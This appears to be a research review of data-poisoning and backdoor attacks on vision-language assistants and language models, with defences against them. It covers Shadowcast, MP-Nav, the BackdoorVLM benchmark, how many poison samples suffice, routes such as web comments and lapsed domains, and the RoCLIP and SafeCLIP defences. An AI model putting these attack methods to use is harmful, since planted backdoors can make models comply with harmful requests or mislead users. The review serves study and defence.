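| Share of training photos altered | Person identified, general request for a description | Person identified, direct question |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 94% | 95% |
| 20% | 85% | 89% |
| 40% | 84% | 85% |
| 60% | 59% | 76% |
| 80% | 51% | 66% |
| 100% | 2% | 7% |

The separation that helps a backdoor probably explains this weakness. Altered photos occupy their own region of the feature space, so they don't interfere with the model learning the name from any unaltered photos. A few unprotected photos that a friend posted could be enough for the model to learn it.

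Someone who wants to identify the person can also clean the photos first, using an image-generating model that removes small pixel changes. After this cleaning, fully altered photos let LLaVA-1.5 identify the person 28% of the time. The method also worked on Qwen-VL and MiniGPT-v2, but Miao and colleagues computed new alterations for each model, and someone posting photos doesn't know which model a stranger will train.

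### Where a backdoor settles in the model

*ProjLens* (2026) examines how the connector stores a backdoor. The researchers trained only this part of LLaVA-1.5, with poisoned samples equal to 10% of the clean ones. They planted four backdoors, one at a time:

- Noise over the whole photo made the assistant refuse to answer (92% success).
- A colour patch made it add a fixed sentence (98%).
- A small icon made it describe a different picture (97%).
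- An oil-painting style made it comply with harmful requests (82%).

Two other versions of the refusal backdoor, one triggered by a small patch and the other by noise in one area of the photo, worked less than 8% of the time. A simple classifier also had trouble using the connector's output to tell these marked photos from clean ones. This supports Liang and colleagues' explanation that a backdoor needs separable features.

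The researchers first looked for individual neurons that respond only to the trigger, and found none. Activity on marked and clean photos was almost identical. They then broke down the change that training had made to the connector's weights, ΔW, into a sum of simple pieces:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece measures how far the input points in one direction, *v*, and adds a proportional amount of another direction, *u*, to the output, scaled by the piece's strength, σ. No single piece dominated the total change, but a few accounted for much of the backdoor's effect. Removing the strongest piece from the second of the connector's two layers raised the refusal model's accuracy on marked photos from 6% to 66%, about the same as its accuracy on clean photos.

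The other backdoors were harder to remove. For the one that made the model describe a different picture, the best removal attempt raised a standard caption score on marked photos from 0.18 to 0.42, while clean photos scored 0.95. The experiment trained only the connector, so it can't show where a backdoor would end up if the language model were trained too, as it is in LLaVA's normal instruction tuning.

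*ProjLens* also compares the connector's outputs before and after poisoning. Poisoning shifted the features of all photos, with or without the trigger, in nearly the same direction. For the refusal backdoor, that direction corresponded to word pieces such as "I" and "m", which begin "I'm sorry". The size of the shift depended on the strength of the encoder's features, and the researchers propose that the trigger alters this strength enough to change the answer.

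A backdoor can affect ordinary photos even when the answers look normal. After poisoning, a score for how likely the assistant was to produce the refusal on clean photos rose from 13% to 51%, although it still answered normally. A test that counts only wrong answers would not detect that change.

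## 2025: Better-chosen concept pairs and a benchmark where the attack failed

Two papers from 2025 give opposite impressions of how well Shadowcast works. Zhang and colleagues made the attack more effective with MP-Nav, a tool that helps an attacker choose which concepts to confuse and which pictures to poison. *BackdoorVLM*, a benchmark published in November, reports a success rate of 0.0% for Shadowcast on two assistants. The benchmark used 200 poison pairs, while Xu and colleagues had needed 50 to make a model identify pictures of Donald Trump as Joe Biden.

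### Choosing what to confuse

Zhang and colleagues criticise earlier attacks for choosing concepts and pictures at random. They argue that such attacks may fail because the many clean examples dilute the poison. MP-Nav plugs into an existing attack and replaces both random choices. It selects two concepts with similar meanings, then *robust* examples to poison.

An attack should need less poison when the two concepts are similar, because the model is already more likely to confuse them. Suppose an assistant looks at an Orvane kettle and gives a rival kettle's name a probability of 5% and "banana" a probability of 0.01%. To raise either wrong answer to 50%, training has to multiply the odds of the rival's name by 19, but the odds of "banana" by about 10,000.

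Similarity may also make the hidden pixel changes more effective. In the earlier two-feature example, these changes moved the Biden photo's features by about 4.8 units, which nearly closed a gap of 5. If two pictures started 12 units apart, the same shift would leave a gap of more than 7, and the model would learn much less about the concept under attack.

The choice of pictures matters too. If a toaster half hides the kettle in a photo, the photo's features mostly describe a kitchen, so poison that imitates them teaches the model little about kettles. *TraceGuard* says that MP-Nav's selection concentrates the poison in one visual neighbourhood. This should help the poison pairs' effects add up, as they did in Nightshade, though the attack might cover a narrower range of photos.

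Zhang and colleagues applied MP-Nav to Shadowcast and to AtoB, an attack on text-based image search. They report that it significantly improved both attacks and left the models' normal performance intact on several datasets. *TraceGuard* reports that Shadowcast succeeded 97.2% of the time and MP-Nav 94.3% on the small set of picture descriptions that Xu and colleagues had used.

Plain Shadowcast's success rate was already near the maximum, which left MP-Nav little room to show a gain, and the two runs probably used different amounts of poison. The percentages of MP-Nav's poison pairs that various detection methods caught are all multiples of five, as they would be with 20 pairs. Shadowcast's percentages include 14 and 17, which would take about 100 pairs. If this inference is right, MP-Nav achieved nearly the same success with about a fifth of the poison.

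### An attacker with a fixed target

An attacker who specifically wants a model to mistake the Orvane for a camping stove can use only half of this method, choosing good pictures, because the pair of concepts is fixed. Researchers were mostly free to choose their concept pairs, so the figure of 50 poison pairs for Trump and Biden is probably closer to a best case than a typical one.

Many attackers would have more freedom, though. A competitor who only wants to hurt the Orvane's sales could try to make assistants mistake it for another kettle that was recalled as a fire risk. Two kettles are much closer concepts than a kettle and a stove, and a customer would be less likely to notice the error. Zhang and colleagues' plain-language summary gives the example of a model that confuses one medicine with another. Two white tablets can look almost identical, and mixing them up could be dangerous.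 If attacks only work between similar concepts, that limit mainly rules out absurd mistakes, which users would catch anyway.

### Twelve attacks under the same conditions

*BackdoorVLM* compares 12 attacks on the 7-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL. The 20,000 clean training examples were captions, short questions with answers, and dialogues about everyday photos, sampled from the kinds of data used to train LLaVA-1.5. In the main test, 200 poisoned examples made up about 1% of the training data. The researchers trained the connector and the whole language model but kept the vision encoder frozen.

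Eleven of the attacks use a trigger in the question, the image or both, and Shadowcast is the only one that works on ordinary photos. The table shows success rates for some of the triggered attacks on the benchmark's five tasks. The text column covers three triggers on both assistants. The overlay is a faint cartoon spread over the whole photo.

| What the backdoor should do | Text triggers | Overlay, LLaVA | Overlay, Qwen | Small patch, LLaVA | Small patch, Qwen |
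|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse to answer | 100% | 97% | 64% | 0% | 5% |
| Add a fixed sentence | 100% | 94% | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| Comply with harmful requests | 100% | 95% | 69% | 32% | 37% |
| Call a car a banana | 18% to 78% | 70% | 36% | 17% | 20% |
| Describe the Mona Lisa | 98% to 100% | 94% | 72% | 1% | 3% |

Text triggers worked nearly every time on four of the five tasks, while the success of image triggers depended heavily on the pattern and the assistant. Even some of the low figures for the patch overstate its effect. LLaVA complied with 36% of the harmful requests before any poisoning, so 32% compliance with the patch does not show that the attack worked.

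When a trigger combined a word with a patch, the assistants mostly learned to respond to the word. On LLaVA, one such backdoor made the model refuse every time the word appeared alone and never when the patch appeared alone. This result is discouraging for anyone planning a trigger-free attack, which has to work through the picture alone.

The benchmark's *concept substitution* task, such as calling a car a banana, was the hardest for text triggers. With 1% poison, no attack of any kind succeeded more than 78% of the time. The model has to recognise the car and change its name within an otherwise normal answer, as in one successful case where the assistant reported that a banana was waiting at a traffic light. A refusal, by contrast, is the same whatever the photo shows, so the model only has to learn when to give it.

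### The zero for Shadowcast

The researchers tested Shadowcast only on concept substitution, because it needs a specific pair of concepts. They made 200 pictures of bananas whose features were meant to resemble those of car photos. After training, neither LLaVA nor Qwen gave the banana answer for any car photo in the test.

*BackdoorVLM* attributes this failure to the concept pair. According to the paper, Shadowcast was designed for concepts from similar domains and doesn't transfer well to a target from another category. That fits MP-Nav's argument, but the benchmark includes no run with a similar pair, such as cars and vans, so it is hard to rule out a mistake in how the researchers rebuilt the attack.

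More poisoned examples might have changed the result. The researchers retested image triggers that had performed poorly on LLaVA at 1%, or 200 poisoned examples, using about 5%, or 1,000. For concept substitution, the patch's success rate rose from 17% to 72%, and that of a faint wave pattern rose from 25% to 68%. On the refusal task, both rose from 0% to 99%. But the retest covered only the patch, the wave pattern and the overlay, not Shadowcast, which had the lowest score of all the image attacks on its task.

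Those three attacks also have the usual advantage of using a trigger: once the model can recognise the trigger, clean photos don't contradict its effect. Shadowcast has no trigger, so clean car photos would keep counteracting it however many poison pairs the attacker added.

### Other attempts to repeat the attack

Several other teams have run Shadowcast, and the best-documented replication supports the original result. In *EntropyScan*, Ge, Wang and colleagues (2026) poisoned models to test a detection method. They trained LLaVA-1.5 on 3,439 samples, using Xu and colleagues' four concept pairs, and averaged the success rates. The poison rates they list correspond to the 5 to 200 poison pairs used in the original study.

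| Poison pairs (approximate) | Poison rate | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.14% | 16% |
| 10 | 0.28% | 22% |
| 20 | 0.57% | 49% |
| 30 | 0.86% | 73% |
| 50 | 1.42% | 81% |
| 100 | 2.85% | 88% |
| 150 | 4.28% | 95% |
| 200 | 5.71% | 95% |

The first row doesn't show that five pairs have much effect. If a clean model again approved of video games about half the time, as in the original study, this one task would add 12.5 percentage points to the average without any poison, and the attack would account for less than four points. The jump from 22% to 73% between 10 and 30 pairs is much better evidence that the attack works, because a fixed tendency of the model couldn't produce it.

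*TraceGuard*'s result and Liu and Zhang's test on golden retrievers also suggest that the attack works. But all three repetitions used conditions similar to Xu and colleagues' own, so they provide little evidence of whether it works with larger or more varied training data.

Some other figures reported for Shadowcast probably measure something else. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports 99.9% to 100% success for it as a comparison method, apparently by testing images that carried a trigger and counting a fixed target text as success. The same doubt applies to the 47.1% that Shen and colleagues report on BLIP-2. Three quite different attacks scored between about 47% and 49% in the same test, which suggests that the measurement has a floor near that level, more likely than that all four attacks are equally strong. Neither study helps to settle whether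 Shadowcast works on ordinary photos.

### Differences that probably don't explain the zero

The amount of poison can't explain the benchmark's result. Ge and colleagues got 73% success with about 30 pairs at a rate below 1%, while *BackdoorVLM* used 200 pairs at about 1%. Poison also appeared nearly as often during training. An average step in the benchmark included 1.3 poison pairs, compared with nearly two in the original study, and the benchmark's training went through the data twice.

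Changes to the vision encoder during training don't explain the failure either, because both teams kept the encoder frozen. The attack might have failed on Qwen because the pictures were made to fool LLaVA's encoder and didn't fool Qwen's. The benchmark's description of the attack doesn't specify which encoder the pictures were made for. But a mismatch wouldn't explain the failure on LLaVA unless the researchers used the wrong encoder there too.

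The training method may matter somewhat. Ge and colleagues used LoRA, which leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains small additions to them, whereas the benchmark's main test updated all the weights of the language model. *BackdoorVLM* also compares the two methods, but only for the patch trigger with 5% poison. With the encoder frozen, concept substitution succeeded 65% of the time with full training and 82% with LoRA. When the encoder was also trainable, it succeeded 77% of the time with full training and 21% with LoRA.

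The first gap is modest and may be partly due to chance, since the paper reports both 65% and 72% for what appears to be the same full-training setup. Nobody has compared the two methods on Shadowcast itself, but the patch results make it unlikely that full training alone would reduce a rate above 80% to zero.

The definitions of success are similar too, since the benchmark also required the false concept, "banana", in place of the true one. But Xu and colleagues asked who was in the picture, which either name could answer. One of the benchmark's questions was what was stopped at the intersection, and almost any language model would predict a vehicle there. That could have made the false answer harder to produce, but no experiment has tested this.

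### Clean cars or an unsuitable pair

The clean data are a more likely cause. Xu and colleagues' 3,500 picture descriptions probably included very few of Trump, whereas cars are common in everyday photos. For the concept-substitution task, the *BackdoorVLM* researchers also kept unaltered examples about cars, so that a backdoor would affect cars only when the trigger was present. Each of these examples contradicts the link that Shadowcast is meant to teach. When Yang and colleagues attacked CLIP, correct pictures of a concept likewise seemed to weaken the poison.

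Clean examples about cars probably don't fully explain the attack's failure. By Nightshade's 2% rule, 200 poison pairs would be enough against 10,000 such examples, which is half of the benchmark's clean data, and cars are unlikely to have made up that much of it. Either the 2% figure doesn't apply to assistants, or something besides the clean data stopped the attack.

In the benchmark's patch test, LLaVA mostly failed to learn to recognise the patch from 200 poisoned examples, so those examples worked rather like ordinary mismatched pairs of car photos and answers about bananas. The model also called cars *without* the patch bananas 11% of the time, up from 0% before training. With the wave pattern, the figure was 10%, and on Qwen it was about 8% for both triggers. With 1,000 examples, LLaVA learned to recognise the patch, and the error on unmarked cars almost disappeared.

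The 200 crude mismatched pairs misled LLaVA about roughly one ordinary car photo in nine, despite the clean data and the strange choice of concepts. This is far from a reliable attack, but the same number of Shadowcast pairs misled it about none. A perfect Shadowcast pair should affect the model in the same way as a mismatched pair, so this failure suggests that something was wrong with the Shadowcast pairs, in addition to any counteracting effect of the clean data.

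The features of the banana pictures may never have come close enough to those of cars. *BackdoorVLM* doesn't report the remaining distance. *TraceGuard* shows how much this could matter. It weakened the link between the two concepts in each poison pair while keeping the amount of poison fixed, and Shadowcast's success rate fell from 97% at full strength to 55% at about half strength and 10% at a fifth. If a car and a banana are too different for the pixel changes to bring together, the attack would lose much of its strength before training began.

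The attack may instead have failed because of the text. In the patch examples, the answers were ordinary statements about cars with "banana" swapped in, which is exactly what the test checked for. The text in a Shadowcast pair describes real bananas, perhaps on a table or in a bowl. A model that had partly learned this link might still not use the word in an answer about traffic. This explanation, like the one based on the distance between features, is conjecture.

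It is also unclear how different two concepts can be before the attack fails. Shadowcast has made LLaVA mistake dogs for a cat on a rug and hamburgers for healthy meals, so the concepts don't have to be as similar as two politicians in suits. But both pairs stay within a broad category, animals or food, and nobody has tested increasingly dissimilar pairs with everything else held constant.

The successful repetitions and the failed one differ in both the clean data and the concept pair, so the published results can't separate the two causes. Two more runs would help, one using Trump and Biden with the benchmark's 20,000 clean examples and the other using the car and the banana with the original 3,500. If only the first attack worked, the concept pair would be the main cause of the failure, whereas if only the second worked, it would be the clean data. Each run should also include mismatched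 image-text pairs with unaltered images, to show whether the model can learn the false link without the pixel changes.

The run with the politicians would need one more control, because everyday photos seldom show Trump. The researchers would have to add correctly labelled photos of him, in gradually increasing numbers, to reproduce the effect the cars may have had in the benchmark.

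## 2025 to 2026: Whether the number of poisons or their share decides

Nobody seems to have measured how the number of poison pairs needed to attack an assistant changes as its clean data grow, but researchers have measured this for text-only language models. In October 2025, a team from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities reported that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of very different sizes. Under the 2% rule from text-to-image models, by contrast, the number needed grows in proportion to the clean data about a concept. The two results probably describe different situations, because a backdoor's trigger almost never appears in clean data, whereas a well-known face or product does.

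### 250 documents in models of four sizes

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model received about 20 tokens per parameter, so the smallest trained on 12 billion tokens and the largest on 260 billion. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data and trained every version three times. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then random gibberish.

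They measured success by *perplexity*, which is high when text is unpredictable. An increase of 50 after the trigger already meant noticeably worse text. With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 documents weren't enough at any size. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest's. If the poisons' share of the data had decided the outcome, the largest model would have needed more than 5,000 documents.

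This comparison increases model size and training data together. Larger models can learn from fewer examples, which might have offset a real effect of diluting the poison. To check this, Souly and colleagues also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text. The backdoor still appeared after roughly the same number of poisoned documents. This is cleaner evidence that the number needed stays constant, but it covers only a fourfold range of data.

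They also resumed the training of Pythia, a language model with 6.9 billion parameters, and planted a backdoor that makes it switch from English to German. They started from three points in its original training, the last after four times as much clean text as the first. From each point, the model learned the backdoor after about four batches containing only poisoned samples. That took some 4,000 samples, too many for a few-sample attack. The result fits the Nightshade tests on finished image generators, where clean data from earlier training no longer seemed to counteract the poison.

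How the poisoned samples were spread across batches also mattered. When many of them shared a batch, the attack needed more in total to succeed. Souly and colleagues suspect that the model has to take a certain number of training steps on poisoned data, however many poisoned samples each step contains.

### A hundred times more clean data in fine-tuning

The same team fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a finished chat model, to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present and refuse them otherwise. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. They summarised the results with a fitted formula, in which β is the number of poisoned samples and *n* the size of the dataset:

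attack success rate ≈ 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

Solving the formula for a success rate of 80% gives about 30 poisoned samples when *n* is 1,000 and 34 when *n* is 100,000. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit the same data, but in any good fit, the number of poisoned samples needed would have to grow nearly as little with *n*.

As the dataset grew, only the harmless material increased. The number of clean harmful requests, which the model should refuse, always equalled the number of poisoned ones. If harmful requests count as the concept, the concept share was therefore 100% in every run, even as the poison rate fell. The experiment shows that unrelated data barely weaken the poison. The 2% rule also implies this, since it counts only related data.

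A second test comes closer to varying the related data, because its clean examples were of the same kind as the poisoned ones. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo to answer in German after a trigger, and all the clean examples were questions with English answers. With 50 to 90 poisoned samples, the attack succeeded more than 80% of the time whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. However, none of the clean questions contained the trigger.

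### Why the trigger changes the arithmetic

Suppose a training set contains exactly the same input many times, with the right answer in *c* cases and a false one in *p* cases. If *q* is the probability that the model gives the false answer, training tries to minimise:

−c × log(1 − q) − p × log(q)

The minimum is at q = p / (c + p). With 5,000 identical photos of the Orvane labelled "kettle" and 100 labelled "stove", the model would say "stove" about 2% of the time. The attacker would need more than 5,000 false pairs to make "stove" the more likely answer. With a trigger, the poisoned photos are a separate input for which *c* is zero, so the best value of *q* is 1 regardless of how many ordinary kettle photos are in the data. The attacker then only needs enough examples for the model to learn the pattern, and the formula doesn't make that number depend on the size of the dataset.

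Language models come close to matching the proportions in their training data when the data directly contradict themselves. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) describes models trained on mathematical problems that each appear once with a correct solution and once with a false one. A model that matched these frequencies would give the correct answer 50% of the total probability it assigns to the two answers. In one experiment on models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, the correct answer's share ranged from about 43% to 55%, depending on how the researchers chose the false answers.

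Photos of a real product aren't identical, so an assistant should fall somewhere between these two cases. A consistent set of far fewer than 5,000 poison pairs might override the clean pairs, as Nightshade's did, because the clean pairs vary so much.

Clean data can even make a backdoor stronger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a small image classifier on 500 digits from 0 to 4 that carried a white patch and the false label 7. The data also included correctly labelled examples of 5, 6, 8 and 9. When the researchers put the patch on new images of those four digits, the classifier classified 9.8% of them as 7s. After they added 9,000 correctly labelled digits from 0 to 4 without the patch to the training data, the figure rose to 60.5%. The classifier almost never mistook digits without the patch for 7s.

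Their explanation is that all the poisoned examples shared two features, the kind of digit and the patch, so the classifier had no basis for linking the label 7 to one rather than the other. The added digits ruled out the kind of digit. Language models behaved similarly. In one experiment, 600 poisoned examples had little effect on Qwen3-8B until the researchers added 20,000 clean ones, which raised the rate of the unwanted behaviour from 8% to 72%.

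An ordinary photo of the Orvane with a correct caption can thus help an attack that teaches a model that the yellow square means "stove", but counteract a trigger-free attack on the kettle itself.

### Planted opinions without a trigger

One study of language models did leave out the trigger. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, planted claims that one real company is better than another, such as Boeing over Airbus or Citroën over Renault. They trained five models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text in which the claims made up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the tokens. They measured how often a model gave a higher probability to a new sentence favouring the chosen company than to the same sentence with the names swapped. Without poison, the models did so 52% to 55% of the time.

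Graf and colleagues report their results by poison rate. Each model trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so the results can also be compared by the number of poison tokens. The table does this for two of the models, sorted by that number.

| Model | Training tokens | Poison rate | Poison tokens | Shift towards the chosen company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million parameters | 2.6 billion | 0.001% | 26,000 | 3.0 points |
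| 65 million parameters | 2.6 billion | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 points |
| 709 million parameters | 28 billion | 0.001% | 284,000 | 11.1 points |
| 65 million parameters | 2.6 billion | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 points |
| 709 million parameters | 28 billion | 0.01% | 2.8 million | 17.6 points |

At the same poisoning rate of 0.001%, the larger model shifted almost four times as far as the smaller one. With nearly the same number of poison tokens, the two models shifted by similar amounts, although one had 11 times as much clean text. Even without a trigger, the shift appears to depend on the number of poison tokens rather than their share.

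The match is looser for other models. About 600,000 poison tokens moved the 150-million-parameter model by 16 points, while 520,000 moved the largest model by only 11. Model size again grew with the data, so the larger models' better learning may have hidden some of the dilution.

The training data also contained little that contradicted the planted claims. Web text often mentions Boeing and Airbus but seldom establishes which is better, and the unpoisoned models were close to neutral. An attacker who wants an assistant to praise the Orvane over a rival kettle would similarly face little contradictory data. Getting the assistant to call the Orvane a stove would be harder, because the poisons would have to outweigh every correctly captioned photo.

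### The two rules applied to three concepts

The table compares a constant 250 poisons with the 2% rule for an obscure product, a fairly well-known one and a world-famous one. All the figures are illustrative.

| Clean pairs about the concept | Poisons needed under a 2% rule | Poisons needed under a constant rule | 250 poisons as a concept share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 10 | 250 | 50% |
| 20,000 | 400 | 250 | 1.25% |
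| 2,000,000 | 40,000 | 250 | 0.0125% |

Both rules require 250 poisons at 12,500 clean pairs. The 2% rule requires fewer poisons than the constant for smaller datasets and more for larger ones. For the famous product it requires 160 times as many, which is roughly a large campaign instead of an afternoon's work.

Real data contain concepts at both ends of this range, even within one subject. The supplement to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* counts medical terms in The Pile, a large text collection. Terms related to depression, strokes and blood pressure were the most frequent, and names of specific medicines were among the rarest.

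Neither rule applies directly to assistants. The 250 poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each. An image caption might have 20, so 250 captions would contain about 5,000 tokens of text instead of 420,000. Each image adds information too, but no one has worked out how many image-text pairs equal one long document.

The constant number of poisoned samples needed also depends on what the model has to learn and how it is trained. In Souly and colleagues' tests on GPT-3.5-turbo, lowering the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model, raised this number from 20 to 90. Anthropic says in its own summary of the study that it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours.

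A follow-up suggests that some behaviours need far more poisoned documents. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tried to get a model that operates a computer to run an attacker's command whenever it reads a rare string of symbols. They planted the poison in 100 billion tokens of pretraining text and then trained the model further on clean data. With 2,500 documents, ten times the supposed constant, the attack succeeded on only 1.4% of prompts, even though they counted a prompt as a success if any of 32 attempts worked. That figure comes from a single training run, and a run with 50,000 documents did slightly worse, so the low figures are mostly noise. With about 500,000 documents, the attack succeeded on 20% of prompts.

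The 2% rule also has problems. It predicts that 10 poison pairs are enough for the obscure product. But when Ge and colleagues repeated Shadowcast, 10 pairs achieved an average success rate of only 22%, even though the data probably contained very few clean pictures of the concepts.

Combining the two rules gives a minimum plus an amount that grows with the clean data:

poisons needed ≈ a + b × clean pairs about the concept

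With 250 for *a* and 2% for *b*, the three products would need 260, 650 and 40,250 poison pairs. The minimum makes up most of the total for the obscure product, and the share of clean data makes up most of it for the famous one. But both values would have to be measured on assistants, and the number of poisons needed may not grow linearly with the clean data. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports that language models recall a fact more reliably the more often it appears in their training data, with the frequency plotted on a logarithmic scale. If resistance to poison follows the same pattern, going from 20,000 to 2,000,000 clean pairs would make the attack harder, but by less than a factor of a hundred.

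Researchers do use the poison rate to study a separate question, general damage to a model. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much worse language models predict clean text as the rate ε rises. The increase in perplexity roughly followed C × ε^a, where the exponent *a* changed with model size and the length of training. They used higher rates than targeted attacks do and didn't measure attack success, so their law can't predict how many pairs it takes to change one concept.

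### What researchers have tested in multimodal training

No one seems to have published an experiment that poisoned an assistant's pretraining while varying the size of the dataset, the size of the model or the number of clean pictures of the concept. *TraceGuard* reviews attacks on models that write text about images, including backdoors planted in instruction tuning and attacks that change how a model describes concepts, but lists no such experiment.

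The nearest evidence comes from other models or other stages. Carlini and Terzis's test on CLIP and the VL-Trojan test on an assistant both varied the amount of clean data, but both used triggers. Yao and colleagues repeated their CLIP attack on YFCC, a noisier collection than the Conceptual Captions data they had used first. They needed more poison pairs for a comparable effect, and success levelled off at about 35 pairs per target photo. They attributed the difference to noise in the data. If they are right, the number of pairs needed for even a single photo depends on the dataset.

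Tran and Nguyen varied only the amount of poison in their backdoor attack on assistants. On a question-answering task, the attack succeeded 73.1% of the time with 1,000 poisoned samples and 73.3% with 3,000. On a captioning task, the rate stayed at about 20%. The attack had reached its limit by 1,000 samples, so the test doesn't show the smallest number that would work or how the amount of clean data would change that number.

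The gap matters because assistants train on more data than any of these experiments used. Qwen3-VL trained on two trillion tokens of images and text, nearly eight times the 260 billion tokens of text in Souly and colleagues' largest run. Their 250 poisoned documents, which total 420,000 tokens, would make up about 0.00002% of Qwen3-VL's data. Extrapolating from that run to Qwen3-VL would assume that neither the scale nor the images matter.

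### From a web page to the training set

Poison has to reach the training data before its number or share matters. For text, Graf and colleagues estimated the chance that a comment posted on a web page ends up in a training set. They found comment sections on 3.4% of 181,857 crawled pages. They then inserted comments into stored copies of such pages, and 71.9% survived the conversion to plain text. Of those, 5.5% were on pages that passed the filters for language and quality. The overall chance is:

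0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 random pages to get 250 documents into the data. Most attempts would fail because the page doesn't accept comments, so an attacker who picked only pages that do would need about 6,300. The estimate relies on a single filtering process, and companies may use stricter ones. Graf and colleagues also tried advertisements, but these were useless because their text isn't part of the page that a typical crawler stores.

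Comments seldom come with a picture, so this route matters less for image-text pairs. For those, the best-documented route is still Carlini and colleagues' purchase of lapsed domains, which lets an attacker replace images but not captions. If the 40,000 images that $60 would have bought were a random sample, and camping stoves were as rare as most of the concepts that Shan and colleagues counted, at most about 16 of the captions would mention camping stoves, even though the total seems large enough for any attack in the table. An attacker would do better to buy the lapsed domain of a camping shop, if one were for sale.

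The developer may then rewrite the text. Graf and colleagues had a language model paraphrase documents that contained several kinds of poison:

| Kind of poison | Share that survived the rewriting |
|---|---|
| Claim that one company is better than another | 65.3% |
| Harmful answer to a request | 70.0% |
| Trigger phrase attached to that request | 6.7% |
| Random gibberish after a trigger | 1.2% |

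Rewriting removed nearly all the odd strings that backdoors depend on, including the kind of gibberish that the 250-document attack needs, but kept most of the fluent false claims. It would therefore protect a developer better against triggers than against ordinary propaganda.

This test involved only text. A model that rewrites image captions can also use the image, which usually lets it correct plain mismatched pairs. Nobody appears to have measured how many clean-label pairs survive this rewriting. Their captions already seem to fit, so the rewriter would probably leave them unchanged. But if the rewriter uses the same vision encoder as the attacker, it may detect the hidden kettle and write "kettle". The pair would then be harmless, because it would link kettle features to the word "kettle".

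Filters that compare images with captions should likewise catch mismatched pairs more easily than clean-label ones.

These studies show that an attack is feasible, but they don't document a real one. Graf and colleagues deliberately avoided posting on live websites. Souly and colleagues note that they didn't demonstrate an end-to-end attack, because their backdoors didn't survive the later training they tried.

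### Clean training afterwards

Poison added during pretraining has to survive all later training. When Souly and colleagues continued Pythia's pretraining on clean text, the German backdoor faded slowly. Training aimed at the behaviour itself weakened the backdoor much faster. Training the poisoned GPT-3.5-turbo models on 50 to 100 German questions with English answers greatly reduced the backdoor's success rate. The same treatment reduced it to nearly zero in Pythia.

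General-purpose tuning gave mixed results. In Hu and colleagues' study, a different version of the backdoor responded to file paths that contained a company's name. It succeeded on 92.0% of prompts after the first stage of clean tuning and on 92.7% after the last. But the poison consisted of about 500,000 documents, 0.1% of the pretraining data, so the result doesn't show that a backdoor created with a few hundred documents would last as long.

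The opinions Graf and colleagues planted were more fragile. After instruction tuning on clean conversations, the smallest model kept about 40% of its shift towards the chosen company, while the two largest kept less than 15%. Part of this drop could come from a change in the test, because the researchers questioned the pretrained models in the same format as the poison but used a chat format after tuning.

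For an assistant, the outcome probably depends on whether later training includes the concept. Instruction data with many correctly described kettles might undo a false link to "stove". An obscure product may never appear in that data, so nothing would correct its name directly. General tuning could still weaken the link, as it did with the opinions about companies.

Clean tuning also helps only against poison planted before it. *DPOison-VL* (2026) describes an attack that uses Shadowcast's pictures of Biden and Trump in preference tuning, a late stage in which the assistant learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Poison planted at that stage would be followed by little or no further training.

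## 2023 to 2026: Finding and removing poison pairs

Instead of relying on later training to weaken the poison, a developer can try to keep the model from learning it. Most defences published since 2023 depend on the poison having a trigger or captions that don't match their images, but Shadowcast's poison pairs have neither. *TraceGuard*, published in September 2026, compares pairs with one another instead of checking each one alone. In its main test, it removed every Shadowcast pair, along with 7.4% of the clean data. But it missed nearly all the poison pairs when the researchers compared them using certain other encoders.

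### Defences built for CLIP

The first defences protected image-text matching models. *Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman, 2023) introduced RoCLIP. (This isn't the Yang whose team attacked whole classes of pictures in CLIP.) Every few passes through the data, RoCLIP replaces each image's own caption with the most similar one from a large random pool. A photo of a dog usually gets another caption about dogs. A photo of a deer that an attacker has captioned "truck" usually gets a caption about something other than trucks, because early in training its features still resemble those of other deer. RoCLIP cut the success rate of the attack on single photos from 93.75% to 12.5% and stopped backdoors from working.

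This protection can be expensive. When Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman (2024), in *Better Safe than Sorry*, ran RoCLIP at a setting strong enough for a poison rate of 0.05%, the model's average accuracy on ten datasets fell by 8 to 10 percentage points. Their replacement, SafeCLIP, works in four steps:

1. Train the vision encoder on images alone and the text encoder on captions alone, so that similar things group together before any image is tied to its caption.
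2. Train once on all the pairs with a very low learning rate.
3. Put the pairs whose image and caption match best into a trusted group. Train normally on that group, and keep training on the images and captions of the other pairs separately.
4. Enlarge the trusted group a little after each pass through the data.

On a million pairs, the defence lowered the poison rate in the trusted group from 0.05% to 0.000375%. The attack succeeded on none of the 16 target photos, compared with 15 without it, and the model's accuracy hardly changed.

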